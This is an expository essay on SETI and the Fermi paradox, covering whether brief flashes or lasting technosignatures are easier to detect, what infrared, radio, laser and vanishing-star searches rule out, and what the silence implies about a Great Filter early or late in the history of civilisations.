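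To apply this to civilisations, Kipping lets a fraction $f_+$ of them go loud, each for a fraction $t_+$ of its lifetime. At any moment, the share that is loud is the duty cycle $\eta = f_+t_+$. Let $L_+$ be the luminosity of a loud civilisation and $L_-$ that of a quiet one. (In this part, $L$ is luminosity, not longevity.) Light spreads out with the square of distance, so a telescope that needs a minimum brightness can see a source out to a distance proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. The volume within that distance grows as its cube, or $L^{3/2}$. Multiplying each volume by the share of civilisations in that state gives the ratio of loud to quiet detections:

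$$\frac{N_+}{N_-} = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\left(\frac{L_+}{L_-}\right)^{3/2} \approx \eta\left(\frac{L_+}{L_-}\right)^{3/2}$$

The approximation holds when $\eta$ is small. Loud civilisations come out ahead if

$$\frac{L_+}{L_-} > \eta^{-2/3}$$

If civilisations are loud for only a millionth of the time, the loud ones must be more than 10,000 times as bright as the quiet ones to outnumber them among detections. A source 10,000 times as bright is visible 100 times as far away, and so throughout a volume a million times as large, which exactly offsets its rarity.

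The energy has to come from somewhere. Suppose that a civilisation has energy $E$ to spend over a lifetime $T$ and uses a share $\alpha$ of it while loud. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with Garrett's growth rate.) Then $L_+$ is $\alpha E/(t_+T)$, and $L_-$ is roughly $E/T$, so the brightness ratio is $\alpha/t_+$. Putting this into the previous result gives

$$\frac{N_+}{N_-} \approx f_+\,\alpha^{3/2}\,t_+^{-1/2} \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha > \left(\frac{t_+}{f_+^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

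If every civilisation goes loud for a millionth of its life, or about four days in 10,000 years, each must release more than 1% of its lifetime energy in that time. The required share rises to about 22% if only one civilisation in a hundred goes loud, and to 100% if only one in a thousand does.

If astronomers measured total power, a nuclear war on Earth would be much harder to detect than our civilisation's ordinary energy use. Kipping calls such a war the brightest thing we could do, and notes that at a SETI meeting in 1971 James Elliot suggested setting off the world's stockpile as a signal. But the arsenal holds only about five days' worth of humanity's ordinary energy use, which is a little over one part in a million of what we would use in 10,000 years at the present rate. By the formula, the war would be easier to detect than the ordinary civilisation only if all the bombs released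 their energy within a microsecond. In gamma rays, the war would be far brighter than the civilisation, which normally emits hardly any, but nobody outside the Solar System would see it.

### When does a flash win?

The power of 3/2 assumes that stars fill space evenly in every direction. That is roughly true nearby, but most of the Galaxy's stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light-years thick. Once a telescope can see well beyond that thickness, looking further adds stars only along the disc. Their number then grows with the square of distance, and so in proportion to luminosity:

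$$\frac{N_+}{N_-} \approx \eta\,\frac{L_+}{L_-} = f_+\alpha$$

Neither $f_+$ nor $\alpha$ can exceed 1, so loud civilisations can't have an advantage. A shorter flash is brighter, which puts more stars within range, but this only offsets the shorter time.

Once a signal is bright enough to be seen from anywhere in the Galaxy, extra brightness brings almost no more stars into range until it reaches other large galaxies. Suppose we can detect quiet civilisations within 1,000 light-years, a range containing about ten million star systems, and loud ones anywhere among the Galaxy's 250 billion stars. Loud civilisations could then be detected around 25,000 times as many stars. But if civilisations are loud only one-millionth of the time, we would still detect 40 quiet ones for every loud one.

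A flash also has to arrive while someone is looking. Kipping's formula is too strict a test of the hypothesis because it describes a single look at the sky. A telescope that watched continuously for ten years would have about 900 times as many chances to catch a four-day flash, and the required brightness ratio would fall from 10,000 to about 100. Telescopes that return to the same stars every few nights could get much of this benefit, though they would easily miss a flash that lasted a few milliseconds. Davenport (2019), in *SETI in the Spatio-Temporal Survey Domain*, estimates that optical surveys of this kind can cover 10 to 100 times as much of the space of possible signals as many radio searches do. Using these surveys also adds little expense, since astronomers are collecting the data anyway.

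Astronomers then have to recognise the flash as artificial. Scientists at first took gamma-ray bursts for nuclear tests. The odd dimming of Boyajian's Star prompted talk of megastructures, but *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) says that the evidence now points to a more natural cause, such as dust or comets. Kipping recommends looking for any event that known astrophysics can't easily explain. Davenport and Bianco, in their part of the *Rubin Observatory LSST Transients and Variable Stars Roadmap* (2022), expect such signals to be exceedingly rare, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If one odd event in a million is artificial, and a test wrongly passes one natural event in 10,000, the test will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. Astronomers may also have nothing more to measure once a flash has faded,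 whereas they can keep observing a lasting source until they understand it.

### Why lasting signs may be easier to find

*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) takes nearly the opposite view to Kipping's. A technosignature is any effect of technology that others could observe, and it can last much longer than its makers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the Drake equation's longevity as the average lifetime of any technosignature.

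Suppose that a sign began $t_i$ years ago at a distance $R$ and lasts for $\tau$ years. Its light is reaching us now only if

$$t_i-\tau \le \frac{R}{c} \le t_i$$

Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, but a sign could have begun at any time in the past ten billion years. We can therefore see a sign that began long ago only if it was still present within roughly the past 100,000 years.

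Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million signs within 1,000 light-years. They made each tenfold range of durations equally likely, up to a billion years, so brief signs were very common. Nearly all the detectable signs lasted more than a million years, and their median age was over 100 million years. This is because a sign's chance of being visible now is proportional to its duration, so if two classes of signs are equally common, the one that lasts ten times as long produces ten times as many detections.

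They also calculated how many signs must have appeared within 1,000 light-years, over the Galaxy's history, for us to expect one now. Assuming signs appear at a steady rate, the answer is ten million if each lasts 1,000 years, 10,000 if each lasts a million years, and ten if each lasts a billion years. Ten million is about one for every star system in that volume.

This doesn't require most civilisations to be long-lived. In one of Balbi and Ćirković's simulations, the hazard rate rises for the first thousand years, stays constant until ten thousand, and then declines. Half of the signs end within about 800 years, but roughly 1% last more than a million. About 30,000 signs are then enough to expect one detection, instead of ten million. A few civilisations could also leave durable objects and die soon afterwards. Balbi and Ćirković think our Voyager probes might outlast us by millions of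 years, and that many of the signs we could detect may come from extinct civilisations.

Searching further away helps us detect brief signs less than Balbi suggested in 2017. Of the civilisations within a billion light-years that communicate for 1,000 years, one in ten million would have signals reaching us now, which is the share that the Drake equation implies. Balbi's share was a tenth, a million times higher, because he also counted signals that are still on their way to us. A larger volume contains more civilisations, but the distant ones must be much brighter for us to detect them.

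Balbi and Ćirković ignore brightness altogether. In their model a sign is either detectable in principle or not, while Kipping's argument depends entirely on how bright it is. The two views fit together if the number of detections depends on both luminosity $L$ and duration $\tau$:

| Sources within reach | Detections grow as | What wins if the total energy $L\tau$ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly through space | $L^{3/2}\tau$ | A short, bright flash |
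| Spread over a flat disc | $L\tau$ | Neither |
| All bright enough to see already | $\tau$ | A long-lasting sign |

Kipping's view applies best to civilisations that have limited energy and are faint except during a crisis, provided that astronomers continuously watch a large, evenly filled region. Balbi and Ćirković's view applies best when telescopes can already detect the sign throughout the search region.

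It also works when energy isn't limited in this way, as with a swarm that draws on its star for a billion years. If civilisations are spread evenly through space, a 30-year flash would have to be about 100,000 times as bright as the star to be as likely as the swarm to be found in a single look at the sky.

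## What have the searches found, and what do they rule out?

Nobody has confirmed a sign of technology from beyond the Earth. How much this rules out varies greatly from one search to another, and the earlier formula for the chance of silence helps to compare them. Suppose a survey examines $n$ objects, would have noticed every case, and finds none. With 95% confidence, the true share $f$ is then no larger than the value that would make such a result a one-in-twenty fluke:

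$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Few surveys would really have noticed every case, so most of the disputes are about what a search could have missed.

### Whole galaxies

A civilisation that put collectors around most of the stars in its galaxy would turn much of the galaxy's light into infrared heat. Astronomers call such a civilisation Type III, on a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

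Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in the third paper of the Ĝ series, looked for such galaxies in the all-sky maps of NASA's infrared telescope WISE. About 100,000 galaxies are large enough to appear as more than points in these maps. The team sorted these sources by colour, removed false ones by eye, and studied the 563 reddest. None had technology turning more than 85% of its starlight into heat, so by the formula fewer than about three galaxies in 100,000 do. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared for the share to exceed 50%, but dust has the same effect in galaxies forming many stars. The survey therefore does little to rule out civilisations that use half of a galaxy's light or less.

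It also looked only for heat at roughly 100 to 600 K. An engine that runs on starlight is most efficient when it gives off heat at just above the temperature of the background sky, so an efficient civilisation's waste heat might be much colder. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, considered whole galaxies hidden behind a cold, opaque screen, perhaps of artificial dust. Such galaxies would be bright microwave sources, and the Planck space telescope's catalogue contains none. That result covers about three million galaxies, including galaxies like ours out to 2.3 billion light-years, so fewer than one in a million is hidden in this way. Lacki combined this with other searches and concluded that Type III societies are so rare that they "basically do not exist". His own limit applies only to galaxies that are completely covered and very cold.

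Two surveys from 2026 try to detect civilisations that use a smaller share of their galaxy's starlight. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all the light of 19,617 galaxies at WISE's longer wavelengths as possible waste heat. This limited the waste heat of a typical galaxy to at most 500 to 900 million times the Sun's output, or 1.7 to 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They concluded that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be producing heat at about 300 K equal to 21% or more of the starlight of a galaxy like ours.

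The 0.016% doesn't follow from their method. For $n$, they count only the galaxies whose possible waste heat is below the threshold. This excludes any galaxy with more waste heat than that, so they were certain to find none. Their figure implies that about 18,600 galaxies were below the threshold. The other thousand or so, about 5% of the sample, are bright enough in the infrared that they could contain such a civilisation, unless dust or another natural source explains the light.

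Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *When Galaxies Glow with Industry*, the fifth paper of the Ĝ series, raise other objections. Huang and colleagues assume that every galaxy has the Milky Way's luminosity, and they discard galaxies with the colours of intense star formation or an active black hole, which might include a real Type III civilisation. (Huang and colleagues reply that the result hardly changes if they keep them.)

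Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each of 129 nearby galaxies, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths from the ultraviolet to the infrared. This helps to distinguish technology from dust, because dust that produces a strong infrared glow should also redden the light from the galaxy's gas, while swarms around the stars needn't. To test their sensitivity, they added simulated swarms of different sizes to the data and tried to recover them. They could detect swarms that caught 4 to 5% of the starlight in old galaxies with little star formation, but in spirals like ours the swarms had to catch about 20%.

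The light from all 129 galaxies could be explained without swarms. Because the sample is so small, this shows only that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain swarms that catch a quarter of the starlight. Active black holes can also distort the estimates. When the model included swarms in the galaxy M77, it attributed 18% of the starlight to them. That figure fell to 10%, with a wide margin of error, after the team excluded the galaxy's bright centre.

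All these limits concern light, and a galaxy's light is a poor guide to its number of stars. Lacki (2018), in *Sunscreen*, considered civilisations that cover only the fainter stars, which are the most numerous and last longest. For example, fifty billion red dwarfs, each with 1% of the Sun's output, give off as much light as 500 million Suns. A civilisation could therefore cover that many, a fifth of the Milky Way's stars, and stay within the typical limit set by Huang and colleagues.

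Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, applying their method to the Sun's surroundings. A complete Dyson swarm around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. The astronomer would be confident of our existence only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years.

The galaxy surveys therefore test for the two visible outcomes, in which either the makers or their successors go on to build, but only if they build on an enormous scale. As with single swarms, the surveys are unlikely to observe the building in progress. If settlers took 100 million years to fill a ten-billion-year-old galaxy, it would have been partly filled for only 1% of its history.

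### Single stars

Searches of individual stars can detect much smaller civilisations. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years, about half the stars within that distance. They looked for stars that were normal in visible light but too bright at the infrared wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres, with no sign of the dust that surrounds young stars. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs. Their infrared light would fit partial Dyson swarms at 100 to 275 K that catch 7 to 17% of the starlight.

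In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars themselves are ordinary in mass, size and composition, and that the available spectra show no sign that they are young. The paper also describes three more candidates, H, I and J, whose infrared signals were too weak for the original list.

A distant galaxy behind each star could explain the same observations. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds apart at 22, so it can't separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Some galaxies with a large black hole, called hot dust-obscured galaxies or hot DOGs, are so dusty that they are nearly invisible in ordinary light but very bright in the infrared.

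*High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) found a galaxy of this kind beside one of the seven. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the others in older surveys, mainly by measuring whether the infrared light was centred on the star. The fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of candidates D and E.

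| Candidate | Swarm that would fit the excess | What follow-up found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K, 8% of the starlight | A radio source almost exactly in line with the star, probably an active galaxy |
| B | 275 K, 7% | Infrared light centred on a radio source about 3 arcseconds away |
| C | 187 K, 14% | Infrared light centred on a faint object, probably a galaxy, 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | 178 K, 16% | Webb shows a galaxy, probably a hot DOG, about 1 arcsecond away |
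| E | 180 K, 8% | Webb shows a galaxy forming many stars about 1 arcsecond away |
| F | 176 K, 17% | A slight shift in the infrared position, but no visible galaxy to blame |
| G | 100 K, 13% | Radio images show an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |

The Webb images leave little doubt that the extra light comes from a separate object, not a swarm around the star. A swarm with the right temperature would be within 0.01 arcseconds of its star, and this object is about a hundred times farther out. At 15 micrometres, star D contributes only about 2% of the total light. The spectra also contain features of galaxies billions of light-years away.

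These two results also weaken the case for the remaining candidates. Before Webb observed D, Ren and colleagues rated the archival evidence for contamination by a galaxy as weak for D and ambiguous for E. Both turned out to have a galaxy behind them, so similarly thin evidence for F, H, I and J isn't a reason to think they lack one. A lack of radio waves isn't good evidence against a background galaxy either, since only 12 of 144 known hot DOGs appear in radio catalogues.

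Suazo and colleagues had considered this problem and thought it could explain only a few candidates. They put the chance that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 12 in a million, which gives two or three chance alignments among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added enough infrared light. For the full five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 alignments. That number is too high, because other tests would have removed many of those galaxies. Nobody yet has a good count of hot DOGs this faint, but a search of millions of stars will still find coincidences that happen to one star in a million.

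If all seven candidates are false, fewer than about one star in 1.5 million has a swarm that the search could detect, according to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026). This assumes that the selection kept every real swarm. If it rejected nine in ten, perhaps because they resembled dusty young stars, the limit would be one in 150,000. The search could entirely miss swarms that are much colder or that catch only 1% of their star's light.

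Taken at face value, the limit allows up to about 170,000 detectable swarms in the Milky Way. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, there would be ten million swarms if every civilisation left one that lasted a billion years, so no more than about 1.7% of civilisations can leave such long-lived swarms. But if each swarm lasts only a million years, the limit allows 1.7 billion of them over ten billion years. The search is therefore evidence mainly against the idea that survivors or successors commonly maintain large swarms for very long periods.

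### Stars that vanish

The VASCO project (Vanishing and Appearing Sources during a Century of Observations) compares photographs of the sky from the 1950s with modern surveys to find stars that have since gone dark. In its first large comparison, about 150,000 of some 600 million catalogued objects had no obvious modern counterpart. The team inspected about 24,000 of these by eye and was left with roughly 100 points of light that appeared only once. None has been confirmed as a star that vanished because of technology.

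We should have expected that result even if civilisations regularly enclose their stars. If one new civilisation per century did so, fewer than one star in the Galaxy would have gone dark in 70 years, on average. The chance that it was among the 600 million objects is less than one in 500.

The argument has since moved to brief flashes. *Discovering vanishing objects in POSS I red images using the Virtual Observatory* (2022), by Solano and colleagues, lists about 5,400 starlike points that appear on the old plates and nowhere else. Some plates contain several at once. *Aligned, Multiple-transient Events in the First Palomar Sky Survey* (2025), by VASCO leader Villarroel and colleagues, suggests that some could be sunlight glinting off flat objects orbiting the Earth years before the first satellite. It reports far fewer flashes inside the Earth's shadow, where sunlight can't reach, than expected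 by chance.

Hambly and Blair (2024), in *On the nature of apparent transient sources on the National Geographic Society–Palomar Observatory Sky Survey glass copy plates*, had already argued that the points are probably flaws in the photographic emulsion, perhaps introduced when the plates were copied. They found that the points differ in shape from the images of real stars. Those who think the points are real flashes reply that a flash lasting less than a second would look sharper than a star, because the air has no time to blur it. Random flaws shouldn't avoid the Earth's shadow, so the finding that the points do would be hard to dismiss if independent teams repeated it with proper allowance for which parts of the sky the plates cover. Examining the original plates would also help. For now, flaws are the simpler explanation, and any real flashes can't be observed again.

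The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, avoids many of these difficulties. It is due to photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years with a digital camera, so astronomers can check a strange event in other exposures and with other telescopes. It should record about 17 billion stars, but if there is one new civilisation per century, the chance that one of those stars goes dark during the survey is under 1%. Rubin is more likely to help detect signs that repeat or that last much longer than it takes to finish a swarm.

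### Radio and laser signals

Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded programme, carried out the survey of 1,327 nearby stars that Garrett cites. The team searched frequencies from 1.1 to 3.45 gigahertz for signals much narrower in frequency than natural sources produce (Price and colleagues, 2020, *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life*). They could have detected a transmitter somewhat less powerful than the old planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, if it was pointed at us. They found none, so fewer than about one in 440 nearby stars has such a transmitter aimed at us all the time.

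Few transmitters would point at us all the time. If each did so only 1% of the time, the survey would probably have caught only about 13 even if all 1,327 stars had one. As many as a quarter of the stars could therefore have a transmitter, and the survey could still have missed them all.

Better analysis can find signals that an earlier search missed. *A deep-learning search for technosignatures from 820 nearby stars*, published by Ma and colleagues in 2023, applied machine learning to Breakthrough Listen data and identified eight promising signals. None reappeared when they looked again. Searches of individual planets have been no more successful. Vidal and colleagues mention a 2026 search for signals from K2-18b, a planet where some astronomers think they have detected a gas that living things produce. Two observatories took part and found no good candidates.

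In *A Search for Laser Emission with Megawatt Thresholds from 5600 FGKM Stars*, Tellis and Marcy (2017) searched spectra from the Keck telescope in Hawaii for laser light, which would appear as unnaturally narrow lines. They found none and concluded that fewer than 0.1% of warm, Earth-sized planets have a civilisation shining such a laser at us. As with radio, we can detect a beam only if it hits us while the telescope is pointed at its source.

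Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, estimated how much of the possible search radio astronomers had completed. They treated a signal's position, distance, frequency, strength, bandwidth, polarisation and timing as the dimensions of a single volume. Searches had covered about $6\times10^{-18}$ of it, like a hot tub's worth of water from all the Earth's oceans. Even a thousandfold increase in coverage since then would raise the share to only $6\times10^{-15}$.

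The fraction depends heavily on where one sets the limits of the volume, and it isn't the chance that a search would have succeeded. If signals were common, searching a small fraction might be enough to find one. But with so little searched, radio silence can't rule out much unless we assume that signals are strong, common and easy to recognise. Like the infrared surveys, these searches test only the two visible outcomes.

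### Objects in the Solar System

A probe might have reached us even if its makers are very far away. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy about 4,500 times in the Earth's lifetime. They reject the argument that the absence of alien probes shows we are alone, because astronomers have barely begun to search for them systematically.

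Earth is a particularly poor place to find old evidence. Erosion and the movement of the crust destroy most traces, and Vidal and colleagues cite work suggesting that artefacts more than about four million years old would be unlikely to survive. If a visitor came once, at a random time in the past 4.5 billion years, the chance that it came within the past four million years is about one in 1,100. New arrivals are also easy to miss, because between 5 and 300 tonnes of material fall to Earth every day and nobody monitors all of it.

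The Moon preserves objects much better. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed most of it in detail, but each pixel of its sharpest images typically covers about half a metre, so one of Ivliev's ten-kilogram backups would usually appear as a single dot among boulders. Among the asteroids, or on a distant orbit, it would be far too faint for current surveys to detect.

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* proposes searching a cubic metre of lunar soil for microscopic grains from Dyson swarms. When a swarm breaks up, some of its material may escape as grains, and a few from all over the Galaxy could end up on the Moon. The search would test for civilisations that built a swarm and lost it long ago, which the infrared surveys miss. Researchers would have to show that a grain was manufactured, and not by humans.

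### How the limits compare

The table gives the largest share consistent with each search's results at 95% confidence, assuming the search would have recognised every case of the kind described.

| What might exist | Largest share still allowed | What could escape the search |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies with over 85% of their starlight turned into warm waste heat | 3 in 100,000 | Civilisations that use less of the light |
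| Galaxies completely hidden behind a cold screen | 1 in a million | Partly covered galaxies |
| Galaxies with swarms catching 25% of the starlight | 2.6% | Civilisations that use only faint stars |
| Nearby stars with a large, warm swarm | 1 in 1.5 million | Cold or thin swarms, and any that the selection rejected |
| Nearby stars with a strong radio transmitter always aimed at us | 1 in 440 | Weak, occasional or differently tuned signals |
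| Stars that someone has recently enclosed | No useful limit | Nearly all of them |
| Small probes in the Solar System | No useful limit | Nearly all of them |

The searches set their strongest limits on galaxy-wide energy use. The limits on swarms around nearby stars are good but incomplete, and there are almost no limits on brief events or faint probes. The results of every search so far are therefore compatible with a ten-kilogram probe, and with a civilisation that was detectable for thirty years and then went quiet.

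## What does the silence say about our own chance of surviving?

We can't tell from the silence alone whether the Great Filter lies behind us or ahead of us. How much the silence should worry us depends on how rare we already thought civilisations were.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to civilisations being common and visible, 5% to their being common but invisible, 5% to their being common but self-destroying, and 70% to their being rare. Seeing no sign of them in the sky, she rules out the first possibility. (The searches so far justify this only if "visible" means something enormous, such as galaxies full of swarms.) She then divides the other three probabilities by 0.8 so that they add up to 100% in the same proportions. The chances that civilisations are common but invisible and that they are common but self-destroying rise to 6.25% each, and the chance that they are rare rises to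 87.5%.

The silence has added only 1.25 percentage points to self-destruction, but that is because she started with 70% on rarity. If we vary that figure and keep the three common possibilities in the same proportions, the results are very different:

| Starting probability that civilisations are rare | Common but self-destroying, before the silence | Common but self-destroying, after the silence |
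|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 5% | 6.25% |
| 99% | 0.167% | 0.168% |

The silence is a serious warning about our future if we were nearly sure that the galaxy should be full of civilisations, but we learn almost nothing about our future from it if we were already nearly sure that the galaxy should be empty.

Even if civilisations are rare, ours might still destroy itself, and she can't estimate that risk from the sky because there are no other cases to look at. Suppose she puts it at 20% after studying weapons and AI. If invisible civilisations count as survivors, her total estimate of self-destruction is about 24%. This is the 6.25% chance that civilisations destroy themselves, plus a fifth of the 87.5% chance that they are rare. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from the case where they are rare, in which the silence has nothing to do with our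 danger.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The high starting figure for rarity is easier to defend than it may seem. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the silence looks puzzling mainly because people put a single best guess into each factor of the Drake equation and forget how uncertain those guesses are.

They show the mistake with a toy example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about $4\times10^{-44}$. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no civilisations in 21% of the draws.

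The average number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation. The median draw gives only about nine, but a few draws in which most factors are high produce very crowded galaxies and pull the average up. When several factors are low in the same draw, the expected number falls below one. If we use only the best guesses, we miss this variation because we treat 100 as certain.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real Drake equation, first by combining published estimates of each factor at random. The mean result was 53 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one, and 10% were so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. Most of the scientists who wrote about the equation were optimists, but their combined estimates still allow a substantial chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

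For the second version they set the ranges themselves. They let most factors vary over one to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and longevity over eight, from a hundred years to ten billion. The origin of life got far more. If life starts at a rate $\lambda$ in each unit of suitable material, and a planet offers a volume $V$ of that material for a time $t$, the chance that it starts at all is

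$$f_l = 1-e^{-\lambda V t}$$

Nobody knows $\lambda$ to within dozens of orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues used a bell curve for its logarithm, centred on one origin of life per suitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That centre is generous, but the curve still gives a 42% chance that life starts on fewer than one suitable planet in ten billion. The full calculation, which does not yet account for the silence, gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

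### Which factor takes the blame?

The silence then changes these figures by an amount that depends on what we think astronomers have established:

| What we take the silence to show | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median share of suitable planets with life | Median longevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| None of 1,000 sampled stars has a civilisation | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
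| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
| None of 100,000 galaxies has a civilisation using most of its starlight | 66% | 54% | $4\times10^{-19}$ | 900,000 years |
| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | $3\times10^{-38}$ | 1 million years |

The estimate for life falls by up to 37 orders of magnitude, while the estimate for longevity never falls by much more than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence gives only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

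This happens because our estimate of the most uncertain factor can change the most. A filter's strength is the number of factors of ten it removes, so a filter of strength 3 lets through one case in a thousand. Suppose the early filter could have any strength from 0 to 200 and the late filter any strength from 0 to 8, with every value equally likely, and that silence requires a combined strength of at least 22. Taking the silence into account raises the late filter's average strength only from 4 to 4.03, because the early filter is nearly always strong enough by itself. If the early filter could be no stronger than 20, the late filter would need a strength of at least 2, and its average would rise from 4 to 6.

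The conclusion depends on how uncertain we are about how likely life is to begin. The very wide range of estimates comes partly from an old calculation about proteins. If a protein tried out its possible shapes at random, it could need more than $10^{200}$ times the age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Before life there was no such selection, so Sandberg and colleagues think the first steps may have been about that improbable. But early chemistry may not have been a random search either. If chemists found a plausible route from simple molecules to something that reproduces, most of the very low estimates would become hard to defend. According to the paper, the conclusion could change if the uncertainty about our past fell below seven orders of magnitude.

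They may also be too confident about the future. They let the share of civilisations that become detectable vary over only two orders of magnitude, while admitting that other researchers intend a wider range. A wider range might be reasonable, because Garrett's figures imply ten million civilisations, almost none of which can have spread visibly. If we are as ignorant about what civilisations turn into as about how life begins, we have no particular reason to place the improbable step in the past.

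A commenter in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox and what reflection it provides*, a LessWrong discussion, complained that people often test such calculations by varying the inputs, and that the paper shouldn't present its Bayesian method as the only right one. The criticism of the presentation is fair, but anyone who varied the rate at which life begins across 200 orders of magnitude would also get many results in which the galaxy is empty.

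### Were the early steps hard?

Earth's history might show whether the early steps were improbable, but it is hard to interpret. Hanson explains why with an example in which someone has an hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by guesswork. With no time limit, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the attempt nearly always fails. When it succeeds, the third lock takes 12 minutes on average and the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each. The fifth is a hundred times as hard as the third but takes only slightly longer, because anyone who spent much longer on it would have run out of time.

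We are in the position of someone who succeeded. That is why the grabby aliens model gives every hard step in our past the same average length, however improbable it was. Hanson saw about five roughly similar periods in the fossil record, although they range from half a billion years to two billion. The same reasoning weakens the argument that life must be easy because it appeared on Earth so early. Take six hard steps in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years. The chance that the first is over within 0.4 billion is

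$$1-\left(1-\frac{0.4}{5.4}\right)^6 \approx 37\%$$

so an early start is perfectly ordinary even if life is extremely improbable.

Bostrom suggests two signs of a hard step: it happened only once, and it took a very long time after its prerequisites were in place. Complex cells with a nucleus are his best example after the origin of life, because they took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones and seem to have done so only once. However, uniqueness is hard to establish. Bostrom lists photosynthesis among the things that evolved several times, while Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, report that its key machinery evolved only once, and probably very early. They add that some biologists doubt whether the origin of complex cells was either improbable or unique.

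*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Daniel Mills and colleagues, 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps at all. On this account, complex cells, animals and people each became possible only when Earth's environment changed to suit them. A step that looks unique may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. Or the first lineage to succeed may have filled the niche and left no room for a second.

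Hanson had noticed part of this difficulty in 1998. Large complex cells first appear in the fossil record at about the time oxygen began to build up in the air, after the iron dissolved in the oceans had finished rusting. If complex cells needed the oxygen, the long wait for them depended on how much iron there was rather than on how improbable the cells were.

If Mills and colleagues are right, biology is less likely to be the early filter, but the filter could still be behind us, because planets with the right sequence of environments might be rare. Supporters of the "Rare Earth" hypothesis say complex life may need, among other things, a large moon, moving continents and a giant planet that clears away comets. If each of these is moderately rare and they are independent, very few planets have them all. Critics reply that life elsewhere might not need them, that Jupiter may not protect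 the Earth much, and that the conditions aren't independent, since a solar system without Jupiter might not have formed an Earth.

Telescopes could eventually help settle whether the filter comes early or late. Wilman and colleagues point out that if a late filter stops civilisations soon after they reach our stage, there should be many planets with signs of life for every one with signs of technology. If planets with life were rare, an early filter would look much more likely.

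### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he would be glad if probes found Mars completely sterile. If life had started independently on two planets around one star, it must have started on millions of others across the Galaxy, so the Great Filter would have to be a step after the origin of life. If the probes found only microbes, the filter could still be the evolution of complex cells or intelligence. A fossil of something like a vertebrate would rule out nearly all the early steps, and Bostrom thinks it would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

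In the example with four possibilities from the beginning, she gave 87.5% to rarity after the silence. Suppose half of this comes from life rarely starting and half from intelligence rarely following. If probes find independent microbes on Mars, the first half is ruled out, and her probability for common, self-destroying civilisations rises from 6.25% to about 11%. If they find a complex fossil that also rules out nine-tenths of the second half, it rises to 37%. A lifeless Mars would be weaker evidence, because Mars may have been a poor place for life. If life had a 50% chance of starting there, assuming it starts easily, a lifeless Mars would lower her probability to about 4%.

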